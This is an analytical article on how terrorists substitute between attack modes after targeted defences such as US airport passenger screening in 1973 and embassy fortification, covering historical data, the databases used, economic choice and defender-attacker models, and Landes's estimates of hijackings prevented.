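# Substitution among terrorist attack modes after targeted countermeasures

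## Hijackings, embassy attacks and the measures taken against them

Substitution among terrorist attack modes occurs when attackers respond to a government's defences against one kind of attack by switching to another. If airports search passengers for guns, a group that used to hijack aircraft might give up, or it might kidnap a businessman instead. If it turned to kidnapping, the searches would have protected aircraft but done much less for public safety as a whole. Researchers have studied substitution mainly through the screening of US airline passengers, which became compulsory in January 1973, and the fortification of US embassies, which came in rounds from the mid-1970s. Terrorism here means violence or the threat of violence against non-combatants, by individuals or non-state groups, to reach a political objective by intimidating an audience beyond the immediate victims (Gaibulloev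 and Sandler, 2019, *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*).

### Terms

An attack mode is a kind of attack, such as hijacking, kidnapping, bombing, assassination or seizing a building and holding hostages. Hardening means making a target or attack mode more difficult, costly or risky for the attacker. A soft target is a person or place with little protection.

Substitution is an attacker's switch from a hardened mode to another mode. For example, once carmakers fit immobilisers, a thief who used to hot-wire cars may start stealing keys. Substitution is one form of displacement, which is any shift of attacks that a countermeasure causes, whether to another mode, target, place or time. If a main road has a speed camera and drivers speed on the next road over instead, they have displaced their speeding to another place.

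A countermeasure can also reduce attacks it was not designed to stop. Any such reduction is called diffusion of benefits, whatever the reason for it. It can happen when two attack modes are complements, meaning that they rise and fall together, so suppressing one also reduces the other. Enders and Sandler (1993) found both substitutes and complements among terrorist attack modes, so a defender cannot assume either relationship.

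### The hijacking wave

On 1 May 1961 a hijacker forced a National Airlines flight from Miami to Key West to fly to Cuba, the first recorded hijacking of a US-registered aircraft. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976*, the economist Landes counted eight such hijackings in 1961-1967 (including this one), 124 in 1968-1972, one in 1973 and ten in 1974-1976. Hijackings in other countries rose similarly but fell less sharply, with 19 in 1961-1967, 174 in 1968-1972 and 56 after that.

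Landes's figures include failed attempts and leave out small private aircraft. Other counts differ somewhat. *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005) reports 20 hijackings of flights from US airports in 1968, a peak of 39 in 1969 and two in 1973. The National Research Council's *Airline Passenger Security Screening* (1996) gives 17 attempts for 1968. Different definitions probably explain part of the gap, because Dugan and colleagues sort flights by where they took off and include private ones. Both their series and Landes's show the steep rise and the abrupt drop.

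Many of the hijackers could not usefully be called terrorists. According to Landes, 96 per cent of them wanted to reach Cuba in 1969, some for political reasons and some to escape prosecution at home. That share fell to 25 per cent by 1972, as news of how Cuba treated hijackers reached the United States, partly through hijackers who had come back. A different type of hijacker appeared in late 1971, when a man using the name D. B. Cooper collected $200,000 in ransom and parachuted out of the aircraft. Nobody has found him, and the seventeen others who tried to copy him all failed. Of the roughly 72 adult offenders caught over the whole period, 17 went to mental institutions. This mix matters when studying substitution because a fugitive trying to reach Cuba would have no reason to switch from hijacking to assassination.

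### Measures against hijackers

Governments and airlines responded with several measures in quick succession. The table combines the chronologies of Landes, Dugan and colleagues and the National Research Council, and gives both dates where they disagree. FAA stands for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation authority.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| September 1970 | President Nixon orders airlines to deploy surveillance equipment at appropriate US airports |
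| October 1970 | Cuba makes hijacking a crime |
| Last quarter of 1970 | Air marshals begin to travel on selected US flights |
| 31 January or 1 February 1972 | The FAA orders tighter screening of all passengers |
| August 1972 | The FAA tells airlines to refuse boarding to anyone who fits a hijacker profile until staff have searched that person |
| 5 December 1972 | The FAA issues emergency rules for screening all passengers and carry-on bags |
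| 5 January 1973 | Compulsory electronic searches of passengers and carry-on bags take effect |
| 3 or 15 February 1973 | The United States and Cuba agree to return hijackers or put them on trial |
| 5 February 1973 | The FAA requires local police at every passenger checkpoint |

The rule of early 1972 let airlines choose one or more of four methods: a behavioural profile, a magnetometer (a metal detector), an identity check or a physical search. An airline could therefore comply without owning a detector. Landes notes that the major airlines began using weapon-screening devices in 1970 on passengers who matched the profile. Screening first applied to every passenger in January 1973.

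The standard list of countermeasures omits some relevant changes. The rear doors of the Boeing 727 and the DC-9 were modified so that they could not open in flight, which stopped hijackers from escaping through them by parachute. Airports outside the United States installed metal detectors at different times. Hijackings of US aircraft dropped sharply after January 1973, though this does not establish how much of the drop screening caused.

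### Embassies

In the 1950s the United States built its embassies to be grand, central and easy to enter. The Congressional Research Service's *Embassy Security* describes how demonstrations and property damage in the 1960s, and then frequent terrorist attacks in the 1970s, eroded that policy. Terrorists also attacked diplomats away from their embassies. They killed two senior American diplomats in Khartoum in 1973, and kidnappers killed a consul in Argentina in 1975 and the ambassador to Lebanon in 1976.

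*Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001) dates the first round of embassy hardening to October 1976, when the United States doubled its spending to fortify and secure its embassies. The State Department's *History of the Bureau of Diplomatic Security* (2011) describes a more gradual process already under way by then. After the Khartoum attack, the department's security office fitted bulletproof glass, put Marine guards in reinforced booths, set up metal detectors for visitors and built safe rooms. Posts had no security budget of their own, so their protection depended heavily on the local security officer and the ambassador's support.

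The same programme protected people as well as buildings. By August 1976 the department's travelling instructors had trained more than 9,000 employees at 107 posts in skills such as defensive driving and personal security. In Buenos Aires the embassy's security officer commanded a protective force of about 300 men, and the ambassador rode in an armour-plated car. Embassy staff were therefore getting harder to attack too, at least in the most dangerous postings, and any assessment of whether attackers moved from embassy buildings to staff has to take this into account.

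A second round, the Security Enhancement Program, began in August 1980, after the 1979 seizure of the Tehran embassy. Congress gave it $136.3 million over five fiscal years. Enders and Sandler's list of policy dates does not include this programme.

The third and largest round followed the bombings of the US embassy in Beirut in April 1983 and of its annex in September 1984. Enders and Sandler date the increase to October 1985 and link it to Public Law 98-533, the 1984 Act to Combat International Terrorism, which authorised $356.3 million for embassy security. Since the law dates from 1984, October 1985 is presumably the date of the spending. That date is also uncertain, because GAO's *Embassy Security* (1986), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the State Department had been using emergency funds to improve its overseas posts since the 1984 bombing.

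Larger sums came after a panel under Admiral Bobby Inman identified 126 facilities with inadequate security in June 1985 and recommended spending $3.5 billion. Congress authorised $2.1 billion in the Omnibus Diplomatic Security and Antiterrorism Act of 1986. Construction was slow. By September 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service, the department had built or upgraded 49 facilities to the new standards. New funding therefore took longer than a quarter to make an embassy hard to attack, whereas a working metal detector made an airport hard to attack more or less immediately.

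### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Much of the evidence on these measures comes from a method with the name interrupted time series, or intervention analysis. It compares a series of counts before and after a policy whose date is known, allowing for the pattern that the series already had. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) applied it to four policies between January 1973 and April 1986, among them metal detectors and embassy security. A simple version for quarterly counts is:

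y_t = a + b·y_{t−1} + c·D_t + e_t

Here y_t is the number of attacks in quarter t, a is a constant, b is the share of the previous quarter's count that carries over, and e_t is chance variation. D_t equals 0 before the policy and 1 afterwards. The coefficient c measures the immediate change. Because some of each quarter's count carries over into the next, the full change builds up gradually towards c/(1 − b).

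Suppose hijackings have averaged ten a quarter, with a = 6 and b = 0.4, and a new policy has an immediate effect of c = −3. The expected count is then 7 in the first quarter, 5.8 in the second and 5.3 in the third, and eventually settles at 5. Simply comparing averages from before and after the policy would mix the early quarters with the later ones and understate the lasting effect.

The analyst also has to choose how the switch variable D changes over time. Enders and Sandler describe an alternative for metal detectors in which D rises by 0.25 in each quarter of 1973, because the major airports outside the United States took most of that year to install them. For the US air raid on Libya in April 1986, they set D to 1 for one quarter and then back to 0.

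The method cannot separate the effects of policies that begin together. Compulsory searches, the agreement with Cuba and the police at checkpoints all began in the first quarter of 1973. In quarterly data, the variables for these policies are identical columns of zeros and ones, and adding more years of data will not tell them apart. Finer timing helps very little. Dugan and colleagues measured the days between one hijacking attempt and the next, but still merged the three policies into one variable, labelled "Metal Detectors". Any effect estimated for that variable is the combined effect of everything that changed in those few weeks.

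The measures differed in scope, so their effects can be partly separated. Cuba's 1970 law should mainly affect hijackings to Cuba, and the FAA's 1972 rule should affect only hijackings of flights from US airports. A drop confined to the hijackings a measure targeted would strengthen the case that the measure caused it.

Governments tend to act when attacks are at their worst, so a wave that was about to subside anyway would produce the same drop after the policy date as an effective measure would. Landes tested this possibility for hijacking as the "fad" hypothesis. Estimates can also shift as new data come in. When Enders and Sandler added 14 quarters to their series of fatal incidents, the increase they had linked to the end of the Cold War shrank from 6.77 to 2.50 incidents a quarter and was no longer statistically significant.

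### What the databases count

ITERATE (International Terrorism: Attributes of Terrorist Events) covers transnational terrorism since 1968. Terrorism is transnational when its attackers, victims or targets involve more than one country, so an attack on a foreign diplomat always qualifies. ITERATE leaves out purely domestic attacks, acts of declared war and guerrilla attacks on military targets. Its coders used news agencies and major US newspapers, but until early 1996 their main source was the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which drew on hundreds of media outlets worldwide.

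The Global Terrorism Database, maintained by a research consortium at the University of Maryland, covers domestic and transnational attacks since 1970. It began with files that the Pinkerton security company had compiled for its clients. Enders, Sandler and Gaibulloev (2010), in *Domestic Versus Transnational Terrorism*, compared it with ITERATE and found that from 1970 to mid-1977 it has about 46 transnational incidents a quarter, against 95 in ITERATE. The Global Terrorism Database distinguishes eight attack modes, where ITERATE has 25, and it groups aircraft hijackings with those of buses, trains and ships. Its detailed records for 1993 are missing because the box fell off a truck. Gaibulloev and Sandler add that Pinkerton undercounted hostage-taking, since its corporate clients had little interest in the abduction of local people. ITERATE is therefore the better source for studying hijackers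 turning to kidnapping in 1973, which requires good data on both kinds of attack in the early years.

Both databases depend on news reports, which cover some attack modes more fully than others. An airliner hijacking is almost impossible to hide, while a family or company may settle a kidnapping without publicity. Enders and colleagues consider counts of incidents with deaths or injuries more accurate than totals that include threats and minor attacks, because reporters and coders take more care over serious events.

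The FAA's hijacking list includes attempts whatever the motive. Landes used it, as did Dugan and colleagues, who had to add other sources to identify the terrorists. The list counts only people who got past the airline's security gates, so it omits a would-be hijacker whom police arrest at the ticket counter with a pistol. Screening can therefore lower the count both by deterring attempts and by catching people before they would be counted.

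## Why an attacker might switch, and when he would not

Knowing when attackers are likely to switch methods makes it easier to interpret a rise in kidnappings after airports began searching passengers. Economists assume that a terrorist group has limited money, people and time and uses them where they do most for its cause. Hardening one attack mode means it requires more of these resources, which affects the group's choices like a price rise. Enders and Sandler (1995), in *Terrorism*, describe models of choice in which attack modes can be substitutes or complements, depending on what the group wants and is able to do. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, a news release about Enders's work, draws the usual conclusion, which is stronger than the theory supports, that when one type of attack requires more resources, "rational terrorists will substitute into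 other similar types of attacks".

### A group with a budget

In the basic model, a group divides fixed resources among attack modes, each of which requires money and people and carries some risk. Under a 1961 law, someone who hijacked a US aircraft risked the death penalty and faced a minimum sentence of 20 years. Air marshals, who numbered about 1,200 at their peak according to Landes, added to the risk, as did the compulsory searches introduced in January 1973, after which the authorities caught every hijacker in his data.

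At least some groups think about their resources this way. In March 2004 Osama Hamdan, an organiser for the Palestinian movement Hamas, told allied organisations not to waste resources and manpower on small operations. *The strategic calculus of terrorism* (Clauset, Heger and colleagues, 2010) quotes his statement as evidence that groups calculate when they choose their tactics.

Cross-price elasticity measures how much the use of one attack mode changes when the price of another changes. It is the percentage change in kidnappings, for example, divided by the percentage change in the price of hijackings that caused it. If a 10 per cent rise in the price of hijackings causes a 5 per cent rise in kidnappings, the elasticity is 0.5. The two modes are substitutes if the elasticity is positive and complements if it is negative.

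Suppose a group has a budget of 100, and a hijacking and a kidnapping cost 10 each. It values them equally and carries out five of each. Then airports install metal detectors, which double the cost of a hijacking to 20. The old plan would now cost 150, so the group has to change it. The new mix depends on how well one mode can replace the other. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of kidnappings to hijackings rises when the relative price of hijackings rises by 1 per cent.

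Write h and k for the numbers of hijackings and kidnappings, p_h and p_k for their prices and B for the budget. A standard way to keep σ constant is to suppose that the group values its attacks at

V = (½·h^r + ½·k^r)^(1/r), where σ = 1/(1 − r)

The halves are the equal weights. The group does best when the last unit of money adds as much value through hijackings as through kidnappings, since otherwise it could gain by moving money from one to the other. With this V, one more hijacking is worth (k/h)^(1/σ) times as much as one more kidnapping. At the best mix that ratio has to equal the ratio of the prices:

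(k/h)^(1/σ) = p_h/p_k, so k = h·(p_h/p_k)^σ

Putting this into the budget, p_h·h + p_k·k = B, gives

h = B / [p_h + p_k·(p_h/p_k)^σ]

With σ = 2, for example, h = 100/(20 + 10 × 4), or about 1.7, and k is four times as large, about 6.7. When σ = 1, the formula for V is undefined, but its limit is √(hk) and the solution for h still holds. When the modes are perfect substitutes, only the total matters to the group, so it buys whichever is cheaper.

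| Elasticity of substitution | Hijackings | Kidnappings | All attacks | Spent on hijackings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price rise | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 59 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 33 |
| Perfect substitutes | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

(Rounding explains why some rows do not add up exactly.)

All of these groups act rationally and hijack less, but kidnappings rise in only two of the four cases. The last column shows why. With a fixed budget, a group can pay for extra kidnappings only if it spends less on hijackings. When σ is 1, the group halves its hijackings as the price doubles, so it still spends 50 on them and has no extra money for kidnappings. When σ is 0.5, it wants to keep some of each so much that it spends more on hijackings than before and gives up some kidnappings to do so.

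### Switching and getting poorer

A price rise affects the group in two ways. Kidnappings become cheap relative to hijackings, which favours switching. The group also becomes poorer, because its budget buys fewer attacks overall. A standard result in microeconomics, the Slutsky equation, separates these effects:

cross-price elasticity = compensated elasticity − budget share × income elasticity

The compensated elasticity is how kidnappings would respond to the price rise if the group received enough money to offset it. The budget share is the fraction of the budget spent on hijackings, and the income elasticity is the percentage by which kidnappings grow when the budget grows by 1 per cent. In the example, the budget share starts at 0.5, the income elasticity is 1 and the compensated elasticity is 0.5σ. For a small price rise, the cross-price elasticity is therefore 0.5σ − 0.5, which is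 −0.25 when σ is 0.5, zero when σ is 1, and 0.5 when σ is 2.

The compensated elasticity can be negative only when there are three or more modes, so with two, any fall in kidnappings comes from the group being poorer. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) gives bombings and bomb hoaxes as an example of complements. Hoaxes presumably frighten people because real bombs go off, so stopping the bombs would make hoaxes less useful even to a group with plenty of money.

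Similar reasoning applies to policies that try to draw terrorists away from violence by making peaceful activities cheaper. Such a policy makes violence less attractive by comparison, but it also leaves the group with more money, some of which it may spend on attacks. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler accept that conciliation reduces terrorism only if the switching effect outweighs the effect of the extra money, a condition they credit to Anderton and Carter. In their 2005 analysis of the rational choice model, Anderton and Carter thought that making ordinary life cheaper might well increase terrorism. Ordinary goods such as food and housing probably take up most of a terrorist's budget, and attacks are a poor replacement for them. Making one particular activity cheaper, such as political participation, would free less money, but the theory does not guarantee that the activity is a substitute for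 terrorism.

Some models produce substitution because of their assumptions. In Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's main model, a group splits fixed resources between targets in two countries until the last unit brings the same payoff in both. Each extra unit spent in a country produces fewer additional attacks than the one before, and defence reduces what every unit produces. If one country strengthens its defences, the return there falls, and the group moves resources to the other country until the returns are equal again, so attacks there always rise. This follows from the assumption that the group's payoff is a weighted sum of its attacks, which means an attack in one country is always worth the same number of attacks in the other. This is the perfect-substitutes case in the table, with diminishing returns added. A group that needed attacks in both countries to make its point could behave differently.

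### What switching requires

An attacker switches between two modes only if both serve his goal, and for hijackers who only wanted to reach Cuba, no other mode of attack did. Brendan Koerner told NPR (2016) that airlines treated these diversions as a risk to manage. Pilots on US flights carried a map of the Caribbean, and the Swiss embassy in Havana, which represented American interests, kept pre-printed forms for requesting the aircraft's return. If a search keeps such a man off the plane, he may look for a boat or stay at home, but he has no reason to kidnap anyone, so his weight on kidnappings in the model is zero.

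The share of hijackers bound for Cuba had fallen sharply by 1972, so there were more potential switchers among hijackers when screening became compulsory than there had been in 1969. Some of them wanted ransom, a motive that Fahey et al. (2011) distinguish from terrorism, and could turn to kidnapping or bank robbery instead.

A group that wants publicity has more options. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that hijackings and other kinds of hostage-taking can both bring ransom, the release of prisoners and heavy media coverage. But the desire for publicity can also limit a group to particular targets. Bier (2005), in *Choosing What to Protect*, cites the observation that an attack on America meant to inspire al-Qaeda's followers needs a target that people in the Middle East would recognise. She adds that success against a heavily guarded place such as the Pentagon may bring more publicity than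 success against a soft target. For attackers who think this way, hardening a target makes an attack more difficult but also more rewarding, and might even attract them.

Rivals and supporters influence the choice too. Clauset and colleagues found that Palestinian groups' competition for public support and the level of that support both affected their use of violence, and that these relationships changed over time. An elasticity estimated from one decade's attacks may therefore be a poor guide to the next decade's.

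Groups can shift money between attack modes more easily than skills. People who know how to get weapons onto an aircraft do not necessarily know how to hide a hostage for months. But groups can learn. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, which carried out many hijackings in the 1960s and 1970s, later turned to attacks on civilians inside Israel. If learning takes years, the response in the first few quarters after a policy will understate the eventual switching, and a longer study will have more trouble attributing the switching to the policy.

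To switch, an attacker also needs an alternative that is still open to him. The State Department trained diplomats in defensive driving while it fortified their embassies, making both the diplomats and the embassies harder to attack. Attackers may instead find a way around the defence, as hijackers later did with plastic guns, and so make the original attack easier again. Or they may turn from terrorism to something else. The African National Congress, whose armed wing had bombed targets in South Africa, suspended these operations once the government lifted its ban on the organisation and showed it was willing to negotiate. In *A transformation of political violence?*, Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri (2026) consider substitution between terrorism and civil war, a more violent alternative.

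To switch, attackers must also know that a mode of attack has become harder or riskier. They can see a screening checkpoint or a new embassy wall, but not which flights carry air marshals if the government keeps this secret. The marshals therefore make hijacking riskier in general without steering hijackers towards particular flights.

The prediction that attackers will switch depends more than it may seem to on the assumption of a fixed budget. Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, distinguish budgets that their owner must use or lose from resources that have other uses. They show that when resources have other uses, each side can treat every contest separately, provided that its total payoff is the sum of the values of the contests it wins and its total cost is the sum of their costs. A terrorist group that can always raise money for an attack worth its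 cost would therefore respond to metal detectors with fewer hijackings but no extra kidnappings, because it would already be carrying out every kidnapping it thought worthwhile. Money saved on hijackings would lead to more kidnappings only if the group had been short of money for them before.

Real groups are probably somewhere in between. Their donations and recruitment fluctuate, and some attacks fund others. According to Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, hostage-taking funded some groups' campaigns after September 2001, when governments were cracking down on money laundering. If a government made kidnapping harder for such a group, it would also reduce the group's funds, so other attacks might fall as well.

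### Lone attackers

The model describes an organisation that plans a series of attacks, but much of today's terrorism in Western countries does not fit this description. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) attributes 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the last five years to lone attackers. It also reports that lone attackers were three times as likely to carry out an attack successfully as groups of two or more, so the 93 per cent overstates their share of plots. If the same ratio held for fatal attacks, they would still account for about 82 per cent of plots.

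A lone attacker usually makes only one attack, so he chooses one mode or none rather than dividing a budget among several attacks. If he can shoot but knows nothing about explosives, and the police make guns hard to get, he can keep trying to get one, choose a weapon that needs no training, such as a knife, or give up. He rarely gets a second chance to apply what he learned from the first attack, although other people may read about him and copy or avoid his method.

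The smooth responses in the table can still appear when the choices of many such people are added together. Suppose ten would-be attackers all plan to use the same mode, and a new measure makes it unavailable. Six know no other way and give up, while four switch. Ten attacks of the original kind are prevented and four of other kinds are added, which looks like a moderate elasticity of substitution within a single group. But that elasticity depends on the mix of people, and it will change when different people take up terrorism.

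Lone attackers also have different alternatives from groups. One person can drive a car into a crowd but can hardly guard a hostage, negotiate and collect a ransom at once. Evidence that groups moved from hijackings to kidnappings in the 1970s is therefore a poor guide to what a lone attacker would do now, though he may switch readily among simple modes. Organised groups remain important elsewhere. Islamic State and its affiliates alone carried out just under 17 per cent of all attacks worldwide, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *GTI 2026 Press Release* (2026).

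### The defender moves first

A second family of models fits the single attack better and includes the defender's choices. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007), the journal version of the work that Bier's report summarises, models a defender who spreads protection over several sites. The attacker sees the protection and attacks the one site where the probability of success, multiplied by its value to him, is highest. The defender does not know how much the attacker values each site. The sites can equally represent different kinds of attack on one place.

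Protecting one site can raise the defender's expected loss. Suppose an attack succeeds half the time at either of two sites, and the defender loses 10 if it succeeds at the small site and 100 if it succeeds at the large one. The attacker is equally likely to prefer either site, and he values success at 20 at the site he prefers and 10 at the other. At first he attacks the site he prefers, and the defender's expected loss is ½ × ½ × 10 + ½ × ½ × 100 = 27.5. The defender then cuts the chance of success at the small site to 10 per cent. An attacker who prefers that site can now expect 20 × 0.1 = 2 there and 10 × 0.5 = 5 at the large one, so he switches. The attacker now chooses the large site whichever he prefers, and the expected loss rises to ½ × 100 = 50. Bier describes the small site in such a case as "too secure", meaning that the defender would be better off protecting it less, even if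 the protection were free.

The result changes if the attacker attacks only when he expects a payoff above 6. The attacker who prefers the small site now gives up because his expected payoffs, 2 and 5, are both too low, while the one who prefers the large site still expects 10 and attacks. The expected loss becomes 25, slightly less than before the hardening. Bier calls this threshold the attacker's opportunity cost. It can include the resources an attack uses up, the expected harm from retaliation and the value of attacking some other country instead. Whether hardening diverts or prevents attacks depends heavily on this threshold, which nobody observes directly.

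Other models change the assumptions. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (Powell 2009) shows that a defender who has to commit resources before the attack should make the attacker's best option as poor as possible. In simple cases, this means protecting the most attractive site until it is no more attractive than the next one, and then protecting both. *Choosing what to protect* (Hausken) objects that Bier and colleagues leave out the attacker's effort. It gives the attacker resources and a unit cost of attack for each target, which brings the game closer to the budget model.

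When each site has its own defender, the defenders can end up competing to be better protected than one another. In *Defending Multiple Terrorist Targets*, Lee (2013) models an attacker who first decides whether to start an operation and later strikes the weakest of several identical targets. Each owner tries not to be the weakest, so together they spend more than they would if they coordinated. Attacks become less frequent, but the reduction is not worth the extra cost. Bier finds similar competition. An agency that counts only attacks in its own sector will record a diverted attack as a success, and Bier warns that a government agency responsible only for aviation may ignore the risks it shifts to other kinds of transport.

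### Raising one price or cutting the whole budget

Governments can also weaken a group's overall ability to attack by seizing its money, arresting its members or discovering its plans. Suppose the police in the earlier example cut the group's budget from 100 to 75 and leave both prices at 10. The group then makes 7.5 attacks in total, whatever the elasticity of substitution. Doubling the price of hijackings left 7.1 attacks when σ was 0.5, 8.3 when it was 2 and 10 with perfect substitutes. The budget cut therefore prevents more attacks than the price increase when σ is above 1, and fewer when it is below 1. Raising every price has the same effect as cutting the budget, so a measure that doubled the price of both modes would halve the number of attacks. The comparison leaves out how much each measure costs the government and how much harm each attack does.

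The number of possible targets strengthens the case for general measures. If a defender has N sites that look alike, each has a 1/N chance of being attacked, while the cost of protecting it stays about the same. Bier concludes that with enough similar sites, it is not worth protecting any of them individually. She imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those of more than 100 storeys. If attackers are willing to attack a 99-storey building instead, the public gains very little. Protecting a few sites makes sense when attackers care about only those few.

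In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, Powell (2007) lets the defender divide spending between individual sites and border defence, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites if they succeed. Kovenock and Roberson compare the cost of such shared measures with the cost of protecting each site separately. If there are 50 airports, a measure that protects them all equally is the cheaper way to provide the level of protection every airport needs, as long as a unit of it costs less than 50 times as much as a unit at one airport. Airports that need more protection can add their own.

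Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003), in *The Ecology of Terror Defense*, treat a group's money, weapons, skills and supporters as a "stock of terror capacity". Governments can reduce the stock directly, slow the flow of new resources into it, make particular attacks less likely to succeed or limit the damage when they happen. The last two leave the stock intact, so attackers can use it for other kinds of attack. If a country vaccinates people against smallpox, terrorists may turn to anthrax. Keohane and Zeckhauser also assume that expected losses grow faster than capacity. If losses rose with the square of capacity, for instance, cutting capacity by a quarter would reduce losses by 44 per cent. They support this assumption mainly by comparing al-Qaeda's attacks in 1998 and 2001, which is weak evidence for a general rule.

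An encyclopedia entry, *Economics and Terrorism*, argues that denying terrorists resources would often work far better than protecting harbours or airports. It cites estimates that al-Qaeda took in $20 million to $50 million a year from 1999 to 2006, about as much as a medium-sized company. Detecting plots early is another general measure, and it also works against people with hardly any money. Vision of Humanity, the website of the Global Terrorism Index, reports that between 2022 and 2025 the authorities foiled 68 per cent of plots involving only adults and 97 per cent of those involving a minor.

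General measures have side effects. A group that loses its donors may take hostages for ransom, so cutting a group's budget can change the mix of attacks as well as their number. Force can also bring in recruits and sympathisers, which Bandyopadhyay and Sandler regard as its biggest drawback. After the US air raid on Libya in April 1986, which used British airbases, attacks on American and British interests rose sharply for three months and took about a year to return to their earlier average.

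## Whether metal detectors reduced hijackings

The FAA's *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) counts 27 attempts to hijack US airliners in 1972, one in 1973 and three in 1974. The 1973 attempt came on 2 January, three days before compulsory searches began, and the next came on 22 February 1974. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* gives the usual explanation, that the new searches ended the wave. The searches probably caused most of the decline, but it had begun some months earlier, and most of the people who stopped hijacking aircraft were not terrorists. Both facts limit how much substitution the searches could have caused.

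### Landes's forecast

Landes expected hijackings to fall when the authorities caught more hijackers and punished them more severely. In simplified form, he estimated

H_t = a + b·P_t + c·J_t + d·S_t + other influences

Here H_t is the number of US hijackings in quarter t, P_t is the probability that the authorities catch a hijacker within a year, J_t is the probability that a caught hijacker goes to prison, and S_t is the expected sentence. If punishment deters hijackers, b, c and d are negative. The other influences include consumer spending, a rough measure of long-run income.

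About half the quarters had no hijackings and therefore no capture rate, so Landes filled these gaps with predictions from a separate regression. He knew the sentences of only 56 offenders, so he averaged them over the previous four quarters. He also used earlier values of the deterrence measures, because a wave of hijackings makes guards more alert and raises the capture rate, which would make deterrence look weaker than it is.

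As a check, he put 143 hijackings in date order and counted the days, and then the flights, between each one and the next. This method uses what happened to each hijacker, but if a measure stopped hijacking completely, there would be no later hijackings in the data to show that it had worked. The quarterly counts avoid this problem because they include quarters with no hijackings.

Both methods linked fewer hijackings to higher probabilities of capture and prison and to longer sentences. The probability of capture averaged 0.45 in 1968-1972, and Landes calculated that if it had been 0.8 throughout, there would have been 68 to 78 fewer US hijackings, a reduction of 55 to 63 per cent.

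The yearly totals do not obviously fit Landes's result. The share of attempts on US airliners that succeeded fell from 68 per cent in 1970 to 30 per cent in 1972, but there were 25 attempts in 1970, 25 in 1971 and 27 in 1972. Minor (1975) concluded in *Skyjacking Crime Control Models* that no measure before 1973 had a visible deterrent effect. Landes could still be right if the ransom hijackings that followed D. B. Cooper's escape would otherwise have pushed the total higher, but the evidence for that comes from his regressions, not the raw counts.

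To estimate the effect of compulsory screening, Landes repeated the regressions with data ending in 1972. The coefficients hardly changed, so the link between capture and hijacking did not depend on the few hijackings after 1972. He then used these coefficients to predict how many hijackings would have occurred from 1973 to the third quarter of 1976 if there had been no compulsory screening and the probability of capture had stayed at its 1972 level. The predictions ranged from 52 to 71. Since 11 hijackings occurred, he estimated that the changes after 1972 had prevented 41 to 60.

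Landes's summary and the abstract of his working paper, *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1960-1976* (Landes 1977), both give the range as 41 to 67, and Dugan and colleagues repeat it. The figure of 60 is probably correct, because dividing Landes's total screening cost by his lowest cost per hijacking prevented gives 60.

Landes's forecast works out at 3.5 to 4.7 hijackings a quarter without screening, down from 6.2 in the peak years of 1968-1972. The actual figure was 0.7. On these numbers, changes after 1972 account for between half and three-quarters of the fall, and the rest reflects conditions already present by the end of that year, including the higher risk of capture.

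The forecast attributes to the new measures everything that the earlier regressions cannot explain, so any other change that discouraged hijackers after 1972 would inflate their estimated effect. It also uses 0.81 as the probability of capture in 1972, although Landes reports elsewhere that the authorities caught 60 per cent of that year's hijackers. A lower starting probability would have raised the forecast.

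Landes attributed about 55 per cent of the reduction in hijackings to screening that stopped people before they boarded, either because guards found the weapon or because the prospect of a search kept the person away. He attributed the remaining 45 per cent to the greater risk of capture during or after a hijacking. Screening contributed to this risk too, since a crew had good reason to think that a hijacker who had passed through a metal detector was bluffing about his gun.

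The agreement with Cuba also raised the risk of capture after a hijacking. But only a quarter of hijackers in 1972 wanted to go to Cuba. Landes reasoned that if this share had persisted, about three-quarters of the 45 per cent was unrelated to the agreement, which would then account for at most about 11 per cent of the prevented hijackings.

Screening could reduce hijackings by catching would-be hijackers or by deterring them, but only those who were deterred would be free to switch to another kind of attack, such as kidnapping. Landes's 55 per cent figure combines the two effects. Arrest records do little to separate them because, according to Minor, most arrests from airport searches were for drugs or other non-violent offences.

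### A passing fad

Hijackings might have declined on their own as a fad passed, since many hijackers plainly copied one another. Landes objected that this explanation is circular if the number of hijackings is the only evidence of the fad. He therefore used hijackings outside the United States as a separate measure, assuming that a worldwide fad would affect them too.

When he added foreign hijackings to his regressions, the effect of capture on US hijackings stayed about the same. Foreign and US hijackings were only modestly linked. Halving the number of foreign hijackings in 1968-1972 was associated with 19 to 23 fewer in the United States, or 15 to 19 per cent. He then tested whether the risk of capture and punishment in the United States explained foreign hijackings. If the fad had created a false link between punishment and hijacking, the same link should have appeared abroad, but none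 of the four US deterrence measures had a statistically significant effect on foreign hijackings, and two had the wrong sign.

A simpler comparison also suggests that metal detectors reduced hijackings. Minor counts 31 hijackings in the United States in 1972 and 31 in the rest of the world. Over the next two years there were 39 elsewhere but only nine in the United States, 77 per cent fewer than if the US total had continued to match the foreign one. The true effect could be larger, because airports in other countries were also installing metal detectors, which may have reduced hijackings there too.

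Private aircraft offer another comparison, since their passengers generally did not go through screening. The FAA lists eight hijackings of US private aircraft in 1970-1972 and five in 1973-1974, so the yearly average barely changed, from 2.7 to 2.5. The average for airliners fell from 26 to two. If hijackings had declined because a fad was dying out, both averages should have fallen. However, the numbers for private aircraft are small, and Minor suspected that some hijackers had turned to helicopters and small charter aircraft because airliners had become too difficult. If so, displacement kept the private total up and exaggerated the contrast with airliners.

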